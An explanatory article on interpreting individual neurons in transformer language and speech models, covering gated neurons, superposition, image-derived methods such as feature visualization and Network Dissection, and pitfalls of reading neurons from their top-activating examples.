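# Explaining individual neurons in language and speech models

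## What a neuron is in a language or speech model

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the constants in that arithmetic (the weights), so a network can work well even when nobody can say how. A neuron is one hidden unit of the network. It takes in a list of numbers and outputs a single number, its activation. Explaining a neuron means saying what kind of input makes its activation large and how that activation affects the network's output.

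Explaining individual neurons is part of mechanistic interpretability, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare to reconstructing source code from a compiled program in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Qwen3-8B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba that is small by present standards, has 36 layers of 12,288 neurons each, or 442,368 in total. The anonymous project *Neuron Persona Library* raised and lowered each one in turn to see how the model's answers changed.

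### From text and sound to vectors

A language model processes text as tokens rather than letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, keeping common words whole and splitting others into pieces. For example, it may keep "door" whole but split "volcanoes" so that "es" is its own token. The model then looks up each token in a table to get a vector that represents it, often a few thousand numbers long. It computes only with vectors until the end, when it produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

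Speech isn't already divided into pieces the way text is. A digital recording of speech typically has 16,000 measurements of air pressure per second, which a model has to condense before a transformer can process them. Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, two widely used speech models from Meta, pass layers of small filters along the waveform to produce one vector for every 320 measurements. OpenAI's Whisper starts from a spectrogram, which shows how much energy each frequency band has over time, and produces vectors at the same rate. The slice of sound behind each vector is called a frame and lasts about 20 milliseconds, so a vowel lasting a tenth of a second spans five frames. A frame hardly ever has meaning by itself, unlike many tokens.

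After this step, the two kinds of model work in much the same way. A row of vectors, one for each token or frame, passes through a stack of transformer blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called the feed-forward layer. The attention layer moves information between positions. In "The secretaries near the cars", it can carry the information that "secretaries" is plural forward to "cars", where the model predicts "has" or "have". The MLP layer processes each position separately. In a text generator, attention only reaches backward, so a neuron's activation at a token depends on that token and the ones before it. In a speech encoder such as HuBERT, attention reaches both ways, so later sound can change the activation at an earlier frame.

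No layer replaces the vector it receives. Each one computes something from it and adds the result, so that at every position:

vector after the block = vector before the block + attention output + MLP output

Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final sum into logits. Because each layer only adds to the sum, the contribution of any single part is itself a vector, which a researcher can isolate and compare with the vectors of particular words.

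### Which numbers count as neurons

An MLP layer of the older kind first multiplies the residual vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long. It then applies a simple function, the nonlinearity, to each number separately. Finally, it multiplies the list by another matrix to bring it back to the width of the residual stream. The neurons are the entries of the longer list. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measures their activations after the nonlinearity, as the rest of this account does.

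Each neuron carries out the same three steps using an input vector and an output vector, both fixed by training. It first takes the dot product of its input vector with the residual vector (multiply the two lists entry by entry, then add up the products). It then applies the nonlinearity to the result. The simplest nonlinearity, ReLU, changes negative numbers to zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The number this produces is the neuron's activation. Finally, the neuron multiplies its output vector by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

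Some models split the MLP layer into many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The neurons are inside the experts, so a neuron does nothing for a token unless the router picks its expert. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that the chosen experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B hold 4,096 neurons.

Older papers use "neuron" more loosely. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021), a survey of the field, uses it for any single dimension of any component's output. In BERT-base, a Google language model from 2018, that gives 768 neurons at the output of each block and 64 in each attention head. BERT-base also has 3,072 MLP neurons per layer, which are separate from these, so two papers on "neurons in BERT" may study entirely different units.

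The narrower use makes sense because nothing in the model's design singles out an individual coordinate of the residual stream over a random direction. If someone rotated the whole stream, so that every coordinate became a mixture of the old ones, and adjusted every matrix that connects to it to match, the model would compute exactly what it did before, apart from small details of how some models normalize their vectors. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say that the stream has no privileged basis, meaning no natural set of axes.

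In the middle of an MLP layer, however, rotating the inputs and then undoing the rotation can change the result. If two neurons have inputs 3 and −1, ReLU turns them into 3 and 0. If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, the inputs become 2.83 and 1.41, ReLU leaves both unchanged, and rotating back gives 3 and −1. The result depends on the axes, so they are part of the computation. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for axes of this sort, which form a privileged basis. They stress that a privileged basis makes concepts more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it.

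In large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found 20 to 60 such outliers among the 1,280 coordinates of a typical layer in a model with 200 million parameters. When they rotated a version of the model, its prediction error barely changed. They also trained models whose residual stream used randomly rotated axes from the start. These learned just as well, and the extreme values disappeared from the stream, so a model can do without them. They tentatively attribute the outliers to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales its updates coordinate by coordinate.

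The choice of axes also affects the size of the circuits researchers find. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit, or small set of units, that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B uses to match a verb to its subject. The circuit was about 100 times smaller when the units were MLP activations than when they were coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which is the same information after one matrix multiplication. They suspect the privileged basis is the reason.

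### A gated neuron in numbers

Most current language models use a slightly more complicated neuron, with two input vectors instead of one. Noam Shazeer described the most common version, SwiGLU, in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted it. Google's Gemma models use a similar version.

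A SwiGLU neuron takes two dot products with the residual vector. One gives the gate input, the other the up input. The gate input goes through a smooth cousin of ReLU called SiLU (or Swish), and the result multiplies the up input:

activation = SiLU(gate input) × up input, where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

If the gate input is 2 and the up input is 3, SiLU(2) is 2 / 1.135, or 1.76, and the activation is 1.76 × 3 = 5.28. If the neuron's output vector began 0.5, −1, 0, the neuron would add 2.64, −5.28, 0 to those coordinates of the stream. With the same gate input but an up input of −3, the activation would be −5.28 and the neuron would add the opposite, −2.64, 5.28, 0. A model may use one direction to make a word more likely and the opposite direction to make it less likely, or for something else.

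| Gate input | Up input | SiLU(gate input) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.27 | −0.81 |
| −1 | −3 | −0.27 | 0.81 |

Each sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, is a pole of the neuron, and the two poles can have different meanings. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" when the prompt is about the password cracker John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron does this through its negative pole, by adding the reverse of its output vector, so collecting only its highest activations would miss this behavior.

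Which pole counts as positive is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both the up vector and the output vector leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*).

A neuron with a negative gate input, as in the lower half of the table, can still have a large activation, even though SiLU never falls below about −0.28. For example, a gate input of −1 and an up input of −20 give an activation of 5.38. There is evidence that models use this negative region. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) traces part of how several language models handle syntax to this region, in a small group of neurons that produce very different outputs for similar inputs.

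A neuron's effect can depend on the signs of its gate and up inputs. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) examines a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open model whose training text is public. The neuron's output vector points towards the word "again", and both its input vectors point away from it. In 67.7 percent of cases the gate input was positive and the up input negative, and the next word was then usually an adverb like "meanwhile" or "instead". Gerstner and Schütze found no pattern when both inputs were positive. The neuron's role was clear only in the 17 percent of cases where both inputs were negative, when it activated most strongly on words like "once", as in "once again". When the residual stream already points towards "again", both dot products are negative, so their product is positive and the neuron adds more "again". A list of the neuron's highest activations would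 have shown the cases without a pattern instead.

The neurons in HuBERT and Whisper have no gate. They use a nonlinearity called GELU, whose output never drops below about −0.17, so all their large activations are positive and their negative activations seldom matter much.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. A well-known example, in an image model, fired for cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues wrote that neurons with one clear meaning seemed to be rare in large language models. The term "polysemantic" describes what a researcher sees when examining a neuron's inputs, without implying a particular cause.

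One hypothesis about the cause, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap slightly. In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but the number that can be almost perpendicular grows exponentially with n. Because the directions overlap, an active concept also looks like faint traces of others, which is called interference.

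*Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrates the effect in a small network trained to represent five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 90 percent of the time, it kept all five and spread them out like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a concept at full strength also registers as each of its neighbours at 31 percent. The nonlinearity can filter out some of this interference, and two rare concepts seldom occur together. This shows that superposition can happen, but not whether it accounts for what people see in full-sized language models.

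If a layer represents concepts as directions and stores more concepts than it has neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic, meaning they respond to more than one concept. Neurons can also be polysemantic when the layer has enough neurons for every concept. For example, a layer might have two neurons and two concepts, where one concept raises both neurons' activations and the other raises the first and lowers the second. Both neurons are polysemantic, but rotating the activations by 45 degrees would align each concept with its own neuron.

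A neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things may instead have a single function that the researcher has missed. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also seemed to respond to unrelated text. Often it was responding to contexts in which "boat" came next, which the analysis tool missed because it only covered the preceding text. Cammarata also proposes an alternative to superposition called recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect new patterns during training, each close to the last. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Tigges and colleagues add that whether a neuron is said to respond to one concept or several depends partly on what one counts as a single concept.

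The distinction matters in practice because superposition is the main argument for sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite activations in terms of a larger set of learned directions. The debate over whether language models need sparse autoencoders intensified again in late 2026.

### Three questions to ask of a neuron

To find out what activates a neuron, researchers usually run the model over a large body of text or speech and look at where the neuron's activation is most extreme.

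What a neuron adds to the output depends on its output vector, which stays the same whatever the input. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". The context determines how far the neuron pushes and in which of two opposite directions, but the neuron always pushes along the same line. What a neuron adds to the output need not resemble what activates it. For example, an automated description of when the "John" neuron fires does not mention John.

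The other two answers don't establish whether the model depends on the neuron. A neuron may fire on every past-tense verb and still not matter, because its output vector is tiny or because later layers don't use it. Sajjad and colleagues therefore distinguish methods that find a concept in a neuron from methods that test the neuron's effect on the model's predictions. Testing the effect requires an intervention. The simplest is ablation, which replaces the activation with zero or with its average and checks how the output changes. Ablation can mislead when neurons are redundant, since removing either of two neurons may change nothing while removing both does. With several hundred thousand neurons, there are too many combinations to test them all.

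## Why methods made for image models had to be changed

Most methods for explaining single units were first developed for image classifiers, networks that take a photograph and score it for each category on a fixed list. The early classifiers were convolutional, meaning that they slide small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called its activation map, and researchers usually treat the whole map as one unit. This unit corresponds fairly closely to an MLP neuron in a transformer, which also applies the same weights at every position, though its positions are tokens or frames rather than places in a picture.

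Two methods for image models shaped later work on text and speech. Feature visualization constructs a picture that strongly activates a unit. Network Dissection compares a unit's activation map with image regions that people have labelled.

### Feature visualization

Feature visualization starts from an image of random noise. For each pixel, the researcher computes the gradient, which is how fast the unit's activation would rise if the pixel became slightly brighter. Every pixel then moves a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and the process repeats. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write each step as:

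new image = old image + step size × gradient of the activation

If the gradient for one pixel is 2 and the step size is 0.01, that pixel's value goes up by 0.02. Training a network uses the same calculation to change the weights instead of the inputs.

By itself, this procedure tends to produce noise. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that a classifier labels "bell pepper" although no person would recognize one in it. To get a readable picture, researchers add a regularizer, an extra condition that keeps the image closer to a natural one. The simplest is a penalty for large differences between neighbouring pixels. Each step then reduces this penalty while raising the activation.

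Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert sorted the regularizers into three families in *Feature Visualization* (2017), the article that made the method popular. The first penalizes fine-grained noise, but also blurs real edges. The second shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. The third and strongest uses another network, trained on photographs, to generate the image. This gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it hard to tell what came from the unit and what came from the generator.

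A search through real photographs can find ones that strongly activate a unit, but it may not show which part of the photograph the unit responds to. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a photograph of a bird on a branch activates a unit, but it doesn't reveal whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. A picture constructed by optimization should contain only what raises the activation.

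A picture constructed to activate a unit can also mislead. In *Feature Visualization*, the picture for one unit looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. When Olah and colleagues optimized several pictures at once and rewarded them for differing from each other, some had no eyes, and the common element was fur. Real photographs confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

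### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the human eye with a score. They assembled a collection of images called Broden, in which people had marked objects, parts, materials and other concepts, most of them down to the pixel. For each unit they found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all places in all images. They enlarged each activation map to the size of the image, kept the region above the threshold, and measured how well it overlapped with each labelled concept. The measure is intersection over union (IoU):

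IoU = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one region

Both counts run over the whole collection before the division. Suppose that the concept is "lamp" and there are only three images:

| Image | Lamp pixels | Pixels above the threshold | In both | In at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp, unit active | 100 | 80 | 60 | 120 |
| Lamp, unit inactive | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| No lamp, unit active | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
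| Total | 150 | 110 | 60 | 200 |

The unit's score for "lamp" is 60 / 200, or 0.30. Missed lamps and false alarms both lower it.

Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its best score was above 0.04. This cutoff is lenient, since two regions of 100 pixels each need to share only 8 to pass, but no unit can meet it for very common concepts. The region above the activation threshold covers about 0.5 percent of all places, so a colour that fills more than about an eighth of all pixels can't reach 0.04 however closely the unit tracks it.

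Bau and colleagues checked the labels by asking people whether each one described the image patches that most activated its unit. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels, compared with 91 percent of labels written by people. The automatic labels did worse in the first layer, where raters accepted 37 percent of them and 82 percent of the human ones, because Broden had few words for simple patterns. A unit that responds to a concept missing from Broden gets a poor score even if a person would understand it at once.

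*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) raises two further objections. Even in the network with the best results, few units had an overlap above 0.04 with a concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit. Overlap between a unit and a concept also doesn't show that the network uses the unit for that concept.

One result from the method still matters for choosing between individual units and other directions in a layer. When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the axes of a layer with 256 units, the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80 percent, although the rotated layer held exactly the same information. So in that network, the individual units matched more distinct concepts than random directions did.

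### Do constructed pictures help people?

For years, researchers judged feature visualizations by eye. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether these visualizations help people predict how a unit in the middle of a network will respond, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They used GoogLeNet, the classifier from *Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

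The ten participants were right 82 percent of the time with constructed images and 92 percent of the time with real photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline. They also answered almost four seconds faster with the photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, the figures were 72 percent for constructed images and 91 percent for photographs, and experts did no better than laypeople. When participants saw only a single strongly activating image, they were still right more often with photographs (73 percent) than with constructed images (about 65 percent).

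This task suits real photographs, because participants also had to judge real photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the aim is to explain how a unit behaves on real inputs. But the main argument for constructed images was that they separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely appears alongside it, as with the bird and the branch, and this experiment didn't test that directly.

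Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether example images help people predict what activates a unit in an image model. They covered part of a photograph with a square in one of two places and asked 323 online participants which version activated the unit more. Someone who knows which part of the photograph matters to the unit should do well at this. Participants who saw images constructed to activate the unit were right 67 percent of the time, and those who saw other kinds of example, including plain photographs, were right 66 or 67 percent of the time. Participants who saw no examples reached 60 percent. Always picking the version that left the main object visible would have given 63 percent, so none of the examples added much.

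Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the original task with nine models, 767 units and more than 130,000 responses. People were more accurate with real photographs than with constructed images in every model tested with both, so the earlier result was not peculiar to GoogLeNet. They then made the task slightly harder for two of the models by drawing the photographs to be judged from the 99th percentile of activations rather than the very top. Accuracy fell almost to chance with constructed images and dropped sharply with real ones. People had therefore learned much less about the rest of a unit's behaviour than about its most extreme activations.

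Feature visualization has improved since these studies. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that the older method produces pictures full of fine-grained noise on newer, deeper networks. Their alternative, MACO, describes an image as a sum of waves. It fixes each wave's strength at its average in natural photographs and optimizes only how the waves line up, which matters more than their strength for human recognition. In a test with 174 people and covered photographs, MACO's pictures helped the participants, while the older method's had no measurable benefit. The test included only units in the output layer, which stand for whole categories.

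Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, optimized pictures to produce the same spread of activations in earlier layers as real images do. For nine inner units, 42 participants got 95 percent of answers right with VITAL, 89 percent with MACO and 87 percent with the older method. The study didn't test real photographs with participants, so it doesn't overturn the earlier results. VITAL also needs the real images that most activate the unit, so it can't replace the search for them.

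More capable image models haven't been easier to explain. None of the nine models that Zimmermann and colleagues tested in 2023 was easier to explain than GoogLeNet, then almost a decade old. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the directions, called features, that a sparse autoencoder finds in six vision transformers. Its 377 participants predicted where a feature would activate on a new image or described what it represented. General-purpose models such as CLIP and DINOv3 scored lower than classifiers of the same size, and a model's score was unrelated to how well it performed its tasks.

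All of this concerns images, so it doesn't show what works for text or speech. But it does remove the reason to assume that a constructed input explains more than a real one. Real examples are also much easier to get when a researcher wants to cover thousands of units at once.

### What changes with text

Both image methods depend on conditions that photographs easily meet. Gradient ascent needs a continuous input, one that can change by tiny amounts, and its result has to make sense to a person. Network Dissection needs an activation map that can be laid over the input, and labels that mark where each concept appears in it.

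A pixel can become slightly brighter, but text is made of discrete tokens, and there is nothing halfway between "cat" and "dog". A language model turns tokens into vectors, and gradient ascent works on those, but the optimized vectors usually match no token. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) point out in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* that replacing each vector with the nearest real token can lose most of the activation. Trying every prompt is impractical because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10^56 prompts of twelve tokens. Text versions of feature visualization therefore search over tokens and use gradients only to suggest replacements.

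The result may also be unreadable. A rough picture of fur is still recognizable, but a prompt optimized only to maximize an activation is gibberish. Researchers can also optimize for fluency, but the measure of fluency comes from a language model. As with picture generators, some of what appears in the result may then come from that extra model.

A neuron in a language model produces one number per token, not a map. Colouring the tokens by activation shows where the neuron fired, but the cause may be elsewhere in the text. For example, if a neuron fires on "bank" only when a river was mentioned earlier, the colour would be on "bank", and a reader could easily miss the river. Thompson and colleagues swapped tokens in prompts for Pythia-12B, an open language model, to see which ones a neuron's activation depended on. A neuron in layer 2 depended on tokens near the end of the prompt, while neurons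 in layers 12 and 17 also depended on earlier ones.

Some inputs that activate a neuron are so rare that a search through real text is likely to miss them. A neuron in layer 10 of Pythia-12B responds to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". Thompson and colleagues found the misspelling by optimization, and they estimate that finding it in real text would have required a large collection. Looking only at this neuron's strongest activations would also be misleading, because almost all of them involve examples, but many unrelated prompts activate it at about half its maximum.

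Grammar is easier to label than meaning. Each word can be labeled as a noun or a verb, so the overlap formula works with tokens in place of pixels. Sarcasm, or the fact that a sentence is about to end in "boat", can't be outlined in the text the way an object can be outlined in an image. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, add that any fixed list of concepts may leave out what the model has learned, a weakness Broden also had.

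### What changes with speech

Speech is continuous, so gradient ascent works on a waveform or a spectrogram much as it does on pixels, but the result is harder to interpret. Most people can't read a spectrogram, so they have to listen to the clips one at a time. A person can see nine pictures at a glance but needs 45 seconds to hear nine five-second clips. If the optimized sound is mostly noise, listening to it won't help explain the neuron.

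A spectrogram looks like a picture, but a neuron in a speech transformer has only one activation per frame. Its activations show when the neuron fired but not which frequencies mattered.

Differences between speakers also make neurons in speech models harder to explain. A child and a man produce the same vowel at different frequencies, and the microphone and room also change the recorded sound. If the clips that most strongly activate a neuron all contain "ee" in a high voice, the neuron may respond to the vowel, to the pitch or to that kind of voice. To separate these possibilities, a researcher needs recordings of the same sound from many speakers and of many sounds from the same speaker.

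Labels for speech sounds also need exact times. A transcript lists what someone said but not when each sound began, so researchers use a program that aligns the transcript with the recording. Neighbouring sounds run into each other, so the boundaries between them are partly a matter of convention. Small timing errors can lower a neuron's score a lot because a sound lasts only a few frames. Suppose that a neuron fires on exactly the five frames of a vowel and the label is one frame late. The neuron's activity and the label overlap on four of the six frames they cover together, so the neuron scores 0.67 even though it detects the vowel perfectly. For a burst of sound two frames long, the same error gives a score of 0.33.

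Automatic descriptions are weaker for sound as well. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) studied music generators and judged that audio models couldn't yet describe features as reliably as language models describe patterns in text. They instead linked features to pitch, loudness and timbre, which a program can measure from the recording without hand labeling.

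### What text offers that images don't

Text also makes neurons easier to explain in one way. A researcher can multiply a neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely, such as "again" for the neuron in OLMo-7B, without running the model on any text. An image classifier allows something similar only for the names of its categories, often 1,000 of them, and a speech encoder such as HuBERT does not output words.

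The other advantage is that a language model can read the examples directly. In 2023, OpenAI researchers gave GPT-4 passages that activated the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, and had it describe each neuron. Unlike Network Dissection, this method does not need a predefined list of concepts. Feldhus and Kopf warn that the descriptions can be too broad and can change with the wording of the prompt. Researchers have also written programs that describe image units in words, but those need a model that connects pictures with language.

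| Method | Image | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct an input by gradient ascent | Works on pixels, with regularizers | Optimized vectors match no token, so the search runs over tokens | Works on the waveform or spectrogram, but people must listen to the result |
| Collect top-activating examples | Quick to view, and at least as helpful as constructed images in the human studies | Readable, but the cause may be in earlier tokens and rare triggers may be missing | Slow to check, and hard to separate the sound from the speaker |
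| Locate the activation | A map over the picture | One number per token | One number per frame, with no frequencies |
| Compare with labels | Outlined regions and IoU | Good for grammar, poor for topic or tone | Sounds need time alignment; programs can measure pitch and loudness |
| Compare the output vector with the vocabulary | Category names only | Every token in the vocabulary | Only in models that output text, such as Whisper |
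| Have a model write the description | Needs a model that handles both images and text | A language model can read the examples directly | Audio models were less reliable in 2025 |

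## Reading a text neuron from what activates it and what it adds to the output

Researchers usually explain a neuron in a language model by searching a large text corpus for the passages where the neuron's activation is most extreme, then using its output vector to work out which words it makes more or less likely.

### Collecting examples

The corpus should resemble the model's training text, including code and other languages if the model learned from them. A neuron for closing HTML tags would never fire on a corpus of novels.

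Storing every activation is impractical. For the 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B, 100 million tokens would produce about 88 terabytes of data at two bytes per activation. Researchers can instead keep a running list of each neuron's highest and lowest activations, for example the top 50 and bottom 50, with the text around them. The lowest ones matter in gated models, where a neuron's negative activations can have their own meaning.

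One token or one document can dominate a list of the passages that activate a neuron most. For many neurons, the special token at the start of a text accounts for most activations, so Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, excluded it when they looked for neurons that detect particular tokens. A single document that repeats one name can also fill the list, so it helps to keep only one passage per document.

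The size of the corpus limits how rare a neuron's triggers can be and still be found. If a neuron fires on a fraction p of all tokens, a corpus of N tokens contains pN examples on average, and the chance that it contains none is about e^(−pN). For a neuron that fires once per million tokens, a corpus of 2 million tokens contains two examples on average and has about a 14 percent chance of containing none. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least 20 examples, a researcher needs about 28 million tokens.

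| How often the neuron fires | Tokens for a 95% chance of one example | Tokens for a 95% chance of 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Once per 10,000 tokens | 30,000 | 280,000 |
| Once per million | 3 million | 28 million |
| Once per 100 million | 300 million | 2.8 billion |

These figures are too low because rare words cluster. If a name appears five times in every article that mentions it, finding 20 different articles that contain it takes five times as many tokens, or 140 million in the middle row.

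The strongest examples are also a tiny part of what a neuron does. If it fires on 1 percent of 100 million tokens, the top 50 examples are 50 out of a million activations. A better sample divides each pole's activation range into bands and takes a few random passages from each. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, show how much the top examples can miss. They compared automatic descriptions of 150 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a language model as the judge. Descriptions based on top-activating examples did worst on passages ranked 100th to 500th by activation, where descriptions that drew on the neurons' weights won 63 to 69 percent of comparisons.

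Top examples can show that a neuron fires on a pattern, but not that it fires whenever the pattern appears. To check this, the researcher searches the corpus for the pattern and looks at the neuron's activation on each match. If nearly all the top passages contain "weather" but the neuron fires on only 30 percent of all uses of "weather", something else in the context must matter.

To find out which earlier words a neuron depends on, the researcher changes one word at a time and runs the model again. Suppose a neuron's activation on "bank" is 6 in "We walked by the river to the bank". If replacing "river" with "road" lowers it to 1.5 and replacing "We" with "They" leaves it at 5.9, the neuron depends on "river". Replacing a word with another of the same length in tokens is safer than deleting it, because a deletion also shifts the position of everything after it. Changing single words can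 still miss a cause when either of two words is enough to keep the activation high, as might be true of "rowed" and "river" in "We rowed down the river to the bank".

### From recurrent cells to key-value memories

Researchers were reading activations by eye before transformers existed. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained recurrent networks to predict *War and Peace* and the Linux source code one character at a time. A recurrent network reads text in order and carries a memory from each character to the next. The researchers coloured each character by the value of one memory cell. One cell started high on each line and slowly fell until the line ended, so it kept track of line length. Others were active inside quotation marks or comments, or became more active as the code was indented further. Training could only link characters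 up to 100 apart, but the quotation cell stayed active through a quotation of about 230 characters. The researchers suspect that it learned from short quotations and generalized to longer ones.

Reading whole texts this way is too slow for a large network. Sajjad and colleagues describe how later researchers used ranked lists instead, such as the 20 five-word contexts that most activated each unit.

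In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) applied ranked lists to the MLP layers of a transformer and proposed an influential view of each neuron as an entry in a memory. In this view, the neuron's input vector is a key that matches certain patterns in the text, and its output vector is a value that the layer retrieves when the key matches.

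They tested this on a model with 16 layers and 65,536 neurons, trained on Wikipedia articles. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, ten per layer, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most. Graduate students in language processing then described every pattern that occurred in at least three of the 25. They labelled a pattern shallow if the examples shared words, and semantic if they shared a topic.

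The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. In most layers, these patterns covered between 65 and 80 percent of the examples. However, a pattern had to appear in only three of 25 examples, and only one person looked at each neuron. Finding several patterns per neuron also fits the idea that many neurons are polysemantic. Most of the top examples of one neuron in layer 5 ended in the word "press", which sometimes meant pressing a button and sometimes meant the news media.

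Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones dominated layers 10 to 16. A neuron in layer 1 responded to text that ended in "substitutes", while one in layer 16 responded to text about television shows, whatever the exact words. Geva and colleagues tested 1,600 neurons by removing the first, last or a random token from the texts that activated them most. Removing the last token changed the activation most, but this had less effect in the upper layers, as expected if those neurons depend less on exact words.

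The values fit the account less well. Geva and colleagues compared the token that each output vector promoted most with the token that came next in the neuron's strongest example. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, and the match rate rose to only 3.5 percent in later layers. That is far above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance, and using a single example is a strict test, but most neurons still showed no clear link between key and value. The link was very clear for some neurons, such as one in layer 15 that promoted "each", which was the next word in 68 percent of its top 50 examples.

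Researchers still use this account. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats the activations as keys and the output vectors as the values they retrieve.

### The interpretability illusion

The concept suggested by a neuron's top examples can depend on the corpus they come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked up the sentences that most activated one unit of BERT in several corpora. Each list on its own suggested a clear concept, but the concept differed between corpora. The top sentences among Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described someone taking out an object, such as a business card.

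Annotators then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set held top examples or random sentences. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for single units, but in only 14 percent of the random sets. So the patterns were mostly real, but they changed with the corpus. Each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four corpora.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. Each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the top examples from different corpora come from different regions. BERT also puts similar sentences close together, so the ten most extreme sentences in almost any direction are likely to share a topic. Finally, people differ in how readily they see patterns, and one annotator recorded almost three times as many patterns per set as another.

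The second reason would explain why random directions gave patterns as often as single units did, in 82 percent of sets. This result shows that a coherent list of top examples isn't enough evidence that a unit represents a concept. The match between units and random directions may not hold for MLP neurons, because the units tested were coordinates of BERT's final output, which has no privileged basis.

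Looking at the whole range of activations is more reliable. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences of each corpus into fifths by activation and counted how often each word appeared in each fifth. For one unit, "quick" became steadily rarer as the activation rose. Within a single corpus, 23 to 30 percent of unit-word pairs showed a steady rise or fall in word frequency as activation increased, compared with 1.7 percent by chance. Only 1.9 percent did so in all four corpora, but this is still far more than chance would produce, so some directions keep their meaning across corpora.

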